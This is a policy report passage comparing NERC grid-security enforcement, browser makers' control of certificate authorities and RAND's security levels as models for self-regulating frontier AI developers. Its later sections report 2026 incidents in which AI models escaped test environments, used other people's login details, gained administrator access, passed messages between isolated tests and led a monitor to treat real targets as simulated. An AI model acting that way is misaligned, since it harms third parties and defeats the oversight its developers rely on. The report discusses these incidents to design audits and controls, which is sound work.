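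The utilities won in September 2020, when FERC and NERC staff dropped the proposal and decided that NERC would file cybersecurity penalties entirely in confidence. The public can no longer see even the anonymous versions, so a reporter today would have nothing like the 765-page file to start from. FERC still publishes general lessons from its own audits, but these don't show how often NERC fines anyone.

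This goes further than the security argument justifies. NERC could have kept each company's name secret until the company had fixed its weaknesses, then published the name with the penalty. An AI body could adopt that rule from the start, with a deadline for publication so that members couldn't stay anonymous by delaying repairs.

### The wall between sharing and enforcement

NERC also runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which collects threat reports from power companies and warns the others. E-ISAC (2026) asks for reports of a wide range of incidents, including drones over a substation, gunfire damage and odd readings from control systems. NERC describes the CIP standards as a foundation that needs to be supplemented with this kind of information because threats change quickly.

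A company that reports a break-in may also be admitting to a violation. Suppose hackers get into a utility through a weakness that it should have patched in May. Other utilities need to know immediately, but if E-ISAC told NERC's enforcement staff, the report could lead to a fine. The utility's lawyers would probably want to investigate for a few weeks before anyone called E-ISAC.

E-ISAC has a code of conduct that separates it from NERC's enforcement work and protects what members tell it. If a company's warning to E-ISAC reveals that it missed a patch, the code prevents the warning from being used as evidence against the company. The company still has to obey the standards, and auditors can find the missed patch on their own.

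Not everyone trusts this separation. In June 2023, according to Utility Dive, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a policy group, found that company lawyers sometimes advise against sharing information with E-ISAC because doing so could lead to liability, including enforcement action. NERC has also had to reassure FERC that E-ISAC doesn't breach companies' confidentiality when it uses its information to help write standards, as RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* reported.

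An AI body could avoid some of the suspicion by having a separate organisation collect incident reports, but its rule-writers would then hear about new dangers later unless that organisation sent them anonymised summaries.

### Paperwork, small sites and slow rules

Critics complain that the CIP standards reward good records more than good security, and FERC's audits lend this some support. In both 2025 and 2026, FERC staff found that most of what companies had in place met the requirements but that security risks remained, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) and Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The staff also recommended precautions that the standards don't require.

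Auditors who visit every three years need records because they have no other way of knowing what happened between visits. Records show whether a company followed a procedure, but they don't show whether a good hacker could get in. The standards require companies to look for vulnerabilities but not to hire people to attack their systems. That would be a more direct test, and FINRA is already required to do it.

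The lighter rules for small sites are a more serious weakness. Five power stations of 400 megawatts each would normally all be low impact, yet an attacker who controlled them together could switch off 2,000 megawatts. In 2026 FERC's auditors found affiliates and outside companies controlling several operators' plants from a single point that qualified as medium impact, while each operator rated itself low. The auditors also found a company that had run new generation above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC. An AI body that let developers classify their own systems should expect similar failures, some of them deliberate.

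FERC has been closing this gap gradually. In 2023 it approved controls on suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved further controls in March 2026 to protect against a coordinated attack on many low-impact sites. Local distribution networks remain outside section 215, although the hackers who cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015 did so through distribution companies.

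The easiest criticism to document is that NERC revises its standards slowly. Virtualization, which lets one physical computer do the work of several, was already common in offices when NERC began a project in 2016 to update the standards for it. NERC submitted the changes to FERC for approval in July 2024, FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). For most of that time, companies that wanted to use newer technology had to fit it into rules written for separate physical machines.

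The new rules also let a company excuse itself from some requirements that its equipment can't meet. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC expressed concern about this but approved the rules, and told NERC to make sure that companies use the exceptions consistently. How well this compromise works will depend on whether auditors challenge companies that overuse the exceptions.

In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen its rules on suppliers within 18 months of the order taking effect. It was worried about threats such as counterfeit code and malicious software hidden in hardware, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). A year later it approved a new version of the physical security standard with a deadline of October 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved*. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC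 to submit one or more reliability standards for data centres and other large computing sites, according to Patel's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads* (2026). Companies that run AI data centres may therefore have to follow NERC standards too.

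## Website certificates: public audits and incident reports enforced by browser makers

The companies that vouch for the identity of websites follow rules almost as detailed as NERC's standards for power companies. Congress gave NERC's standards legal force, whereas the website companies comply because browser makers can put them out of business if they break the rules.

### How one careless authority endangers every website

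When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor who has intercepted the connection. The bank's server therefore presents a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a private company, signs the file after confirming that the applicant controls the name.

The browser accepts the signature only if it leads back to a "root" certificate on a list that comes with the browser or operating system. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) each keep such a list and decide which authorities belong on it.

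Almost any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website. Even if the bank chooses its own authority carefully, a criminal who hacks a careless one can get a certificate in the bank's name, and browsers will accept it. The bank can publish a record naming the authorities it uses, but this helps only if the other authorities check it.

Website owners pay the certificate authorities, but the people who visit the websites suffer most from a false certificate. An owner mainly wants a cheap certificate that works in every browser, so authorities have little commercial reason to be careful. Safe harbor programmes for children's websites have the same problem.

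### A forum with no powers

Certificate authorities and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, which its *Bylaws* describe as a voluntary gathering with "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". A proposal needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and at least half of the browser makers' votes plus one. Members have at least a week to discuss it and a week to vote, both on a public mailing list. A review of patent claims then takes at least 30 days, so a rule can be final in about seven weeks, whereas NERC's response to SolarWinds took years.

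*Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022* (Zacharopoulos, 2024) records a May 2024 vote in which 21 certificate authorities took part but only three browser makers did (Apple, Google and Mozilla). Any two of those three could have blocked the proposal.

The Forum's face-to-face meetings open with a warning not to discuss prices, costs, customers or planned services. An AI body made up of rivals would need a similar rule, though safety talks would often involve unreleased models.

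The main rulebook is the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which first took effect in 2012. It states that its rules are not mandatory until browser makers adopt and enforce them. Browser makers can go further than the Forum. In 2019 they proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398, and most certificate authorities voted against it. Apple imposed the limit anyway from September 2020, Google and Mozilla did the same, and the Forum changed its rulebook to match.

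A second rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025), contains the security duties. An authority must keep the systems that hold its root keys on a physically separate network and require at least two people to authenticate before anyone can reach them. It must cut off a departing employee's access within 24 hours. Every year it must also have skilled, independent testers attack its systems, which NERC's standards don't require.

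The rule on fixing weaknesses is looser than NERC's. Each authority sets its own deadlines based on its own risk assessment, so it could choose generous ones. But it must publish them, so anyone can compare them with a competitor's.

### From the yearly audit to the incident report

An outside auditor examines each authority at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered. Most audits follow either WebTrust, a scheme that accountants' organisations developed, or standards from ETSI, a European standards institute. The auditor must be independent, hold the scheme's licence or accreditation, and normally carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. The authority must publish the report within three months of the end of the audit period. If it misses the deadline, it must provide a letter of explanation signed by the auditor. The authority can keep its disaster plans private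 but must show them to the auditor, which is another form of tiered disclosure.

Between audits, the authority must check a random sample of at least 3% of its new certificates every quarter. Since March 2025, it has also had to use software to check each certificate for errors before signing it.

Outsiders can check certificates through Certificate Transparency, a system Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar hack described below. Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally sends a version of it to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry, usually within a day. Chrome has required these timestamps for new certificates since 2018, and Apple and Mozilla now require them too.

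An operator can't secretly delete an entry from a log. Its software calculates a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until only one fingerprint is left. Deleting or altering an old certificate would change the final fingerprint, and anyone who had saved the earlier one could detect this. To prove that a log of *n* certificates contains a particular one, the operator needs only about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

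A bank can monitor the logs and report any certificate issued in its name that it didn't request. But the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if someone checks them.

Once an authority learns of a fault, it must revoke the certificate, which means publicly declaring it invalid. It has 24 hours if someone has stolen the website's key, and five days for most other faults, including wrong details in the certificate. Anyone can report a problem, and the authority must reply with its preliminary findings within 24 hours. Each authority must also have a plan for revoking many certificates at once and test it every year.

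Finally, an authority that breaks a rule must explain the violation in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public fault-tracking system. It has 72 hours to post a first report, two weeks for a full one and a week to answer questions, according to the Control Yuan's *調查報告* (2026), an investigation by Taiwan's government watchdog. The full report must give a timeline, the causes and the remedies. Anyone can join the discussion, and other authorities can check whether they have made the same mistake.

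These reports are common. Mozilla (2024) charted 136 open incidents from the first five months of 2024, involving many of the largest authorities. Authorities accept much more public exposure than INPO's members do because promptly reporting a small mistake rarely does them lasting harm, while concealing one can put them out of business. Polinsky and Shavell recommend a similar difference in consequences.

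### DigiNotar: a hack that the authority hid

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. An auditor had certified it against a European standard, but in the summer of 2011 a hacker broke in and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn browser makers. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Google had programmed Chrome to accept certificates for Google's own sites only from certain authorities, so Chrome rejected the false one, which other browsers accepted.

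The Dutch security company Fox-IT found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, and that someone could have been reading their email. It also found that a single login with a weak password gave access to all of DigiNotar's certificate servers, and that the public web servers ran outdated software. Any competent penetration tester would probably have found these faults. The Forum adopted its first network security rules the following year.

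Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days. Mozilla kept accepting the certificates for Dutch government sites at the government's request, but stopped once Fox-IT's findings cast doubt on them too. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give the government time to replace certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September. Mozilla still cites the case to show why authorities must be able to revoke certificates.

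### Symantec: the largest authority

In September 2015 Google noticed in the public logs that Symantec, an American security company, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said employees had created it for a test, and it dismissed them. Symantec first counted 23 unauthorised test certificates, but after Google found more, the total passed 2,500. Google then made Symantec log every new certificate, nearly two years before it required this of all issuers.

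In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a small certificate company called SSLMate, searched the logs and found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. An investigation then showed that Symantec had let four outside partners approve certificates without supervising them properly. Google said in March that this cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading. Symantec was counting certificates with proven faults, whereas Google was counting those that nobody could rely on because the partners' checks were poor.

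Google couldn't treat Symantec like DigiNotar, because Symantec's certificates accounted for about 42% of the certificate checks made by Firefox users' browsers, according to figures Google cited. Instead, Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October. Symantec meanwhile sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the buyer. In October, Mozilla postponed its own final step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still hadn't replaced their Symantec certificates.

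### Entrust: a small mistake and a bad response

In March 2024, Ryan Dickson of Google alerted Entrust, another large American certificate authority, to a problem with certificates for which Entrust had also verified the owner's legal identity. About 26,668 of them lacked a required link to Entrust's policies, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024).

Entrust should have revoked the certificates within five days. At first it kept issuing them. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link did not affect security and that revocation would harm its customers, and it proposed changing the rule. It relented after heavy criticism, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of the certificates. It had to open another public incident report about the delay, *Delayed revocation of EV TLS certificates with missing cPSuri*, which van Brouwershaven (2024) wrote for the company.

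Mozilla (2024) considered the original incidents relatively minor but thought Entrust's response had made them much worse. Entrust had promised in 2020, after similar delays, that it would never again decide not to revoke certificates. Mozilla gave Entrust until 7 June to explain what had gone wrong and propose measurable improvements.

Members of the public then compared Entrust's report with its old promises, line by line. One found that several "new" actions nearly repeated commitments from 2020, and that Entrust had not explained what its new "change control board" would decide. Others objected that Entrust charged extra for tools that would let customers replace certificates automatically. These reviewers were volunteers, though a regulator's staff might have found the same problems.

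On 27 June, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, citing six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. Mozilla followed on 31 July. Wilson (2024) explained in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's latest commitments did not differ meaningfully from those of 2020. Apple chose a cut-off date of 15 November, according to DigiCert.

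Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024) reported that Entrust's chief executive told customers the events had "no security implications". He may have been right about the link missing from the certificates, but the browser makers were judging whether Entrust would act quickly in a real emergency, and its record gave them little reason to think it would.

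Certificates that Entrust had issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired. Mozilla uses the start date in the certificate, so the last old ones would expire by 2 January 2026, according to SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended* (2024). Google instead uses timestamps from the public logs, which are harder for a dishonest authority to backdate. As SSLMate's title suggests, the removal still caused more disruption than intended.

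Entrust (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor. By September, Sectigo (2025) had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system.

### Removals and new rules since Entrust

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (May 2025) announced the removal of two more authorities, Netlock of Hungary and Chunghwa Telecom, which issued certificates for Taiwan's government websites. In 2024 Chunghwa issued 6,450 certificates with one formatting error and 12,911 with another, and missed the five-day deadline both times. Officials at Taiwan's digital ministry told the Control Yuan, the government watchdog, that each agency installs its own certificates, so thousands of agencies could not have replaced theirs in time. The Control Yuan replied that the ministry could outsource the work but would still be responsible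 for it.

Chunghwa's yearly audits had not helped. In October 2023 its auditor raised no concern about compliance with the Baseline Requirements. The next report, in October 2024, criticised the late revocations, but Chunghwa had already disclosed them on Bugzilla months earlier.

The latest failure was more dangerous. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had created eight of its signing keys with almost no randomness, so outsiders could easily work out the secret part and use it to impersonate other websites. Google blocked the affected keys and removed one of eMudhra's two roots from Chrome's list. eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026) advised website owners how to find and replace the affected certificates.

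eMudhra announced that it would leave the business, but it did not convince Google that its other keys were safe. Google therefore set a cut-off date for the second root as well, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026). The Baseline Requirements make an auditor witness the creation of a root key or review it afterwards, but only recommend this for many of the lower-level keys that an authority creates for itself. That gap may explain why nobody had noticed the weak ones.

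The Forum is also making certificates expire sooner:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Shorter lifetimes limit the damage from a bad certificate and push website owners to automate replacement, which removes Entrust's and Chunghwa's main excuse for late revocation. They also speed up phased removals, because an authority's last certificates will expire within 47 days of a cut-off instead of 398. Apple's Clint Wilson wrote the proposal. HARICA, a Greek academic authority, thought 100 days would be enough, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*.

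Browser makers still act alone when they think the Forum's rules are too weak. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave certificate authorities just over three months to stop using P-256, a type of signing key that the June 2026 Baseline Requirements still allowed. Google wants the web to move faster towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

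### Why authorities obey

A public certificate authority can't survive if browser makers stop trusting its certificates. Chrome has about 72% of the browser market, according to figures the Control Yuan cites, and few website owners would buy a certificate that gives most of their visitors a security warning. In Becker's terms, the penalty is the loss of the whole business. It resembles expulsion from FINRA, except that it isn't backed by law.

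The chance of detection is also high for faults that appear in the certificates, because Google, a competitor or a volunteer can search the logs without the authority's cooperation. It is much lower for faults inside the authority, such as DigiNotar's shared login or eMudhra's weak keys.

Removing a certificate authority in phases makes the threat of removal believable because its customers have time to switch. Google gave Entrust's customers more than four months' notice. Unlike FINRA's brokers, who have no alternative, website owners can buy a certificate from another authority, often within minutes.

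The browser makers' incentives probably matter just as much. Browser makers don't depend on fees from certificate authorities, and false certificates harm their users, so they have a more direct reason to protect the public than most other gatekeepers do.

### Too much power, or too little?

A handful of browser makers can put a certificate authority out of business without a hearing or an independent appeal. One of them, Google, also runs its own certificate authority, so when it stops trusting another one, it removes a competitor. Taiwan's Control Yuan noted that Google's announcement about Chunghwa did not say which specific rules the company had broken. Section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act wouldn't let FINRA discipline a member without naming the rules it had broken. Mozilla was much fairer to Entrust. It listed the incidents, invited a reply, took public comments and explained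 its decision, but Google had already made the outcome almost inevitable.

Governments have started to challenge browser makers' control over which certificate authorities to trust. A 2024 European Union law requires browsers to recognise a class of certificates from authorities that European governments supervise. Security researchers objected that this could stop browser makers from removing a bad authority quickly. The final law lets browser makers take precautions when they have well-founded security concerns.

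Browser makers may also be too lenient with the largest authorities. They stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, while some of Symantec's certificates kept working for 19 months after Google first proposed removing them. Part of the difference is justified, since a hacker was actively exploiting DigiNotar. The treatment of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to a huge number of websites, is harder to judge. In March 2020 it left more than a million faulty certificates unrevoked at the deadline to avoid breaking the sites that used them, and browsers continued to trust it. This may be because it had reported the fault promptly and openly, unlike DigiNotar. But everyone involved also knows that removing Let's Encrypt would break a large part of the web.

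### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI?

A self-regulatory body for AI could separate writing standards from enforcing them, as the certificate system does. The CA/Browser Forum writes the standards, but each browser maker decides for itself which certificate authorities to stop trusting. This carries less antitrust risk than a joint decision to expel one. AI would still need companies that can enforce standards as the browser makers do.

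| Possible gatekeeper | What it could withdraw | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computing power and a place in their online model shops | Several own or invest in AI developers |
| Large customers | Contracts | They care most about their own losses |
| Insurers | Cover for accidents and lawsuits | A developer can operate without it |

Cloud providers have the most power, because most developers can't train or sell a large model without rented computers. They also have the worst conflicts of interest. Google develops its own models, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A cloud provider that cut off a developer would lose a major customer and perhaps the value of its shares in that developer, whereas a browser maker loses almost nothing when it removes a certificate authority.

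Large customers look more promising. A government or a big bank could refuse to buy models from developers that fail an audit, and neither has a reason to protect any particular developer. But a bank will worry more about errors and leaked data than about a model that helps a stranger build a weapon. Insurers would care about harm to strangers if courts made developers pay for it, though Peach Bottom's insurer didn't get the plant's problems fixed in time.

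The analogy to AI is weakest on evidence. A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so logging it publicly reveals very little. Volunteers could build the case against Entrust only because the evidence was public. An AI developer can't publish its model weights, its unfixed security holes or a working method of misuse. Software can check a certificate's format in a fraction of a second, but no program can check whether a model is safe.

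Phased removal wouldn't always work for AI models either. Most of Entrust's old certificates were harmless, so browsers could accept them until they expired. A model that can help with a biological attack is just as dangerous when existing customers use it as when new ones do, and once people have downloaded its weights, nobody can revoke the copies.

Some evidence about AI could still go into a public log, such as each model's release date, the version of the safety framework that applied, the auditor's name and the number of reported incidents. For a secret document, the developer could log only its fingerprint. If an official asked a year later for a report on a model's ability to write attack code, and the developer had changed a single word, the report's fingerprint wouldn't match the logged one. The log couldn't show that the tests were any good, but it would stop the developer from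 secretly rewriting the results after an accident.

Public incident reports would transfer more easily to AI. A developer whose agent escaped from a test environment could report it publicly on the same timetable as a certificate authority, leaving out the technical details of any weakness until the developer had fixed it. Engineers at other companies could ask awkward questions and, after the next incident, check whether the developer had kept its promises.

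## Security requirements for AI developers and how compliance could be checked

Frontier AI developers have no security rulebook comparable to the one for certificate authorities, which is so specific that a volunteer can point to the rule a company has broken. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes the closest equivalent, a scale of five security levels.

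The scale covers only part of what a security duty should contain. A full duty would require developers to protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. It would also require them to keep models inside their test environments, limit what their AI agents can access, and hold suppliers and outside testers to the same standard.

### RAND's five levels

Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably withstand, and includes the measures from the levels below it.

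| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
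| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built sites and equipment, planned years ahead |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is large. SL2 does not cover disloyal employees, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The speed limit in SL4 works because model weights are very large files. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it, which gives the developer time to notice. A written answer is tiny by comparison, but a popular service sends out so many that it would need a higher limit, which would let a thief copy the model faster.

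RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. The experts agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can do, so the top two levels are the least certain. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

In July 2026 RAND added a parallel scale for research secrets. Such secrets are harder to protect than weights, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, because some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to coordinate a two-to-three-year effort to make SL5 possible.

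Developers have adopted RAND's ideas only loosely. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mixture of standards, including RAND's levels. Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but belongs to the company's own scale.

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer meets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists substantial work, such as blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it doesn't name a RAND level. Some companies may have been missing basic measures. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail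 SL2.

### What other security rules got wrong

Mitch and colleagues compared eight American security regimes: NERC's and those covering chemical plants, nuclear plants, classified information, defence contractors, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. Few of these regimes publish data on how secure companies are, so the researchers couldn't say which worked best. They had much better evidence of how companies avoid complying.

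Letting companies certify their own security is the clearest mistake. The Defense Department used to accept contractors' own statements about their cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

Independent checks can also fail. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used for payment-card security found that some missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies could get certified. A self-regulatory body for AI would need to test its auditors' tools as well as its members' systems.

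Regulators can also have too few staff to check compliance. American health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, but the office that enforces them at one point had only 60 investigators. The programme that approves cloud services for the US government fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved ones. An AI industry body would have only a handful of members to check, which makes the work more manageable, but few people have the skills to do it.

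It is harder to decide how precise the rules should be. A rule requiring a fence around every site with dangerous chemicals is easy to check but makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus. Requiring sites to keep intruders out would suit the laboratory better but, like brokers' general security duties, is harder to check. Mitch and colleagues think AI needs both kinds of rule, which would set fixed basic measures but give developers more freedom in how they stop the strongest attackers.

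Many of the advanced measures don't yet have a standard that an auditor could use. The researchers compared 126 of RAND's measures, from SL2 to SL4, with five existing sets of standards and guidance and found gaps in some of the most important areas, including monitoring of how people and software use the model weights. An AI body would therefore have to write some of its own tests.

Most of the regimes punish companies sparingly and prefer to agree a plan with them for fixing problems. This is sensible if companies that ignore the plan face harsher consequences. The chemical security programme can no longer impose any, because its legal authority expired in 2023. Government enforcement powers can lapse even when no one has decided that the danger has passed.

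### Four ways to apply the rules to AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch four arrangements for AI security, which differ most in what they could force a developer to do.

| Arrangement | Developers covered | What it could compel | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and a regulator | All above a risk threshold | Inspections and government hacking tests | Large fines, or a halt to training or release |
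| Federal purchasing rules | Those whose models federal agencies use | An outside assessment and regular renewal | Loss of federal work |
| Industry consortium | Those that join | An outside audit and repairs | Public loss of certification |
| Voluntary cooperation | None | Nothing | None |

The regulator would sort developers by the computing power they used to train their models and apply the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates danger, since a newer model may be more capable with less of it. The strictest rules would aim for roughly SL3 or SL4, so they might not stop a state that made stealing a model its top priority. The purchasing rules would go further and require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret government data.

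The regulator's example fines for the worst violations start at $10 million, plus $5 million for each day the problem continues. The study also suggests capping fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would reach a 2% cap of $200 million after 38 days. Further delay would add no more fines, so the power to halt training would then matter more than the fines.

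The consortium most resembles the body that AI companies plan. Members would register their models and undergo an outside audit, and certified models would appear on a public list. A member that failed the audit would have to fix the problems by a deadline or risk losing its certificate. A separate panel would hear appeals.

RAND's researchers rate this arrangement "medium-low" for both security and compliance. They expect it to set easier rules so that companies will join, although they think members might be more willing to follow rules they helped write. This is plausible, but Responsible Care's members also wrote their own rules.

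The consortium's committees would include people from leading developers, and government representatives would have no vote. One committee would decide who gets a certificate and another would approve the auditors. An AI body should keep developers' staff out of both decisions, just as Britain's press charter keeps serving editors off a regulator's board.

Mitch and colleagues also argue that industry-led regimes still depend on government powers, citing NERC and the payment-card standard. They are right about NERC, but the card networks enforce their standard through contracts, and a shop that can't take cards loses customers. The card standard is better evidence that a private body needs a gatekeeper, which could be the government or a company.

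### What the 2026 incidents exposed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These tests measure how well a model can hack, so the companies switch off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of its research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not understand how serious it was and let the tests resume after repairs. OpenAI had monitoring software that could have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in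 at Hugging Face, but the software wasn't running on these tests.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a test environment from an outside partner, Irregular, had an open internet connection by mistake, so Anthropic's models could get online without breaking out. The models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, affecting three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

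That review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September after finding more runs with internet access. In July, Anthropic had mainly blamed the faulty set-up, but it now concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in August. The institute had deliberately given one of Anthropic's models internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

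A developer could protect its weights very well and still have incidents like these. RAND limited its 2024 scale to the theft or copying of weights and acknowledged that other kinds of security mattered too. Its measures mostly keep attackers away from something valuable, whereas a test environment may contain nothing worth stealing but hold a model that can attack other people. Irregular's experience shows how different the two problems are, since its chief executive helped write RAND's report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

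Some of RAND's measures would help if developers also applied them to tests. SL3, for instance, calls for two independent layers of security. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one, the configuration of the test environment. It also admits that its big security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

A security duty should also cover agents' permissions. During the OpenAI incident, agents found and used other people's login details, gained administrator access to a research cluster, and passed messages between tests that should have been separate. RAND's lowest security level already includes limiting each account to the access it needs. An agent's account should follow the same rule and expire when its task ends. Agents in separate tests also need to be isolated from each other, because cutting off the internet won't stop them from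 sharing what they find on an internal system.

Outside evaluators also need rules, since they may have access to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic now asks them to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and watch each run live. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin. These conditions are sensible, but an evaluator that works for several developers could face a different list from each. A self-regulatory body could write one list for all developers to use.

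The list would have to allow some risky tests, because testing a model only against unrealistic targets may understate its capabilities, and some tests need internet access. For these tests, the evaluator must be able to detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

### The body's own security

A self-regulatory body that tested its members' models would be an outside evaluator too, so a model could escape from its systems. If the body held unreleased models as well as details of members' weaknesses, it would be an even more attractive target for thieves.

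Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, and gives a copy of a secret to a body with the same 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that the secret is stolen in a given year rises to almost 10%. A break-in at the body could also expose every other member's secrets. The body's security should therefore be at least as strong as that of its best-protected member, and preferably stronger.

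RAND's security levels support the same conclusion. From SL3 upwards, an organisation's suppliers must match its security, so a developer at SL4 would undermine its protection by sending its weights to a body at SL2. But Mitch and colleagues set no security standard for their proposed consortium, even though members would give it technical details and security documents.

Inspectors can best protect a developer's confidential information by holding less of it. They could test an unreleased model on the developer's own computers, read the detailed findings there, and take away only their conclusions and a digital fingerprint of each document, so they could check whether the developer later altered it.

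Inspectors would still remember members' secrets, so the body would have to limit how many rivals each inspector visits and stop inspectors from moving straight to a job with a member. If it had to hold any model weights, it should keep each member's on a separate system and have outsiders regularly try to break into those systems. It should also report any breach of its own systems to the members affected, as FINRA must.

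### A clause that an auditor could check

Serious incidents are too rare for an auditor to find reliably by reading a small sample of test runs. If an auditor had picked 300 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, the chance of seeing any of the six break-ins would have been about 1%. Missing safety checks are easier to find. If 1% of runs had started without a check that the environment was sealed, the same sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

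The check wouldn't be enough by itself. OpenAI's models reached the internet through an internal service they were allowed to use, so outside testers also have to attack the services a test environment relies on. An AI monitor can't replace a sealed environment either. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed its most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

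A clause on test environments could read as follows. The numbers are only a starting point.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | This clause covers every test of a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards, including tests by outside evaluators. The environment must block all connections, direct or indirect, that the member has not approved in writing. If a test needs the internet, a live monitor must be able to stop it. |
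| Evidence | For each run, the member keeps the list of approved connections, the result of the check before the run, the full network log and a record of any alerts for two years. |
| Tester | The self-regulatory body appoints an outside team that did not build or operate the environment. The team examines 300 runs that it picks at random and tries to break out of each type of environment in use. |
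| Frequency | The member checks the environment before every run. The outside team tests it every six months, and again before the member uses it for a more capable model. |
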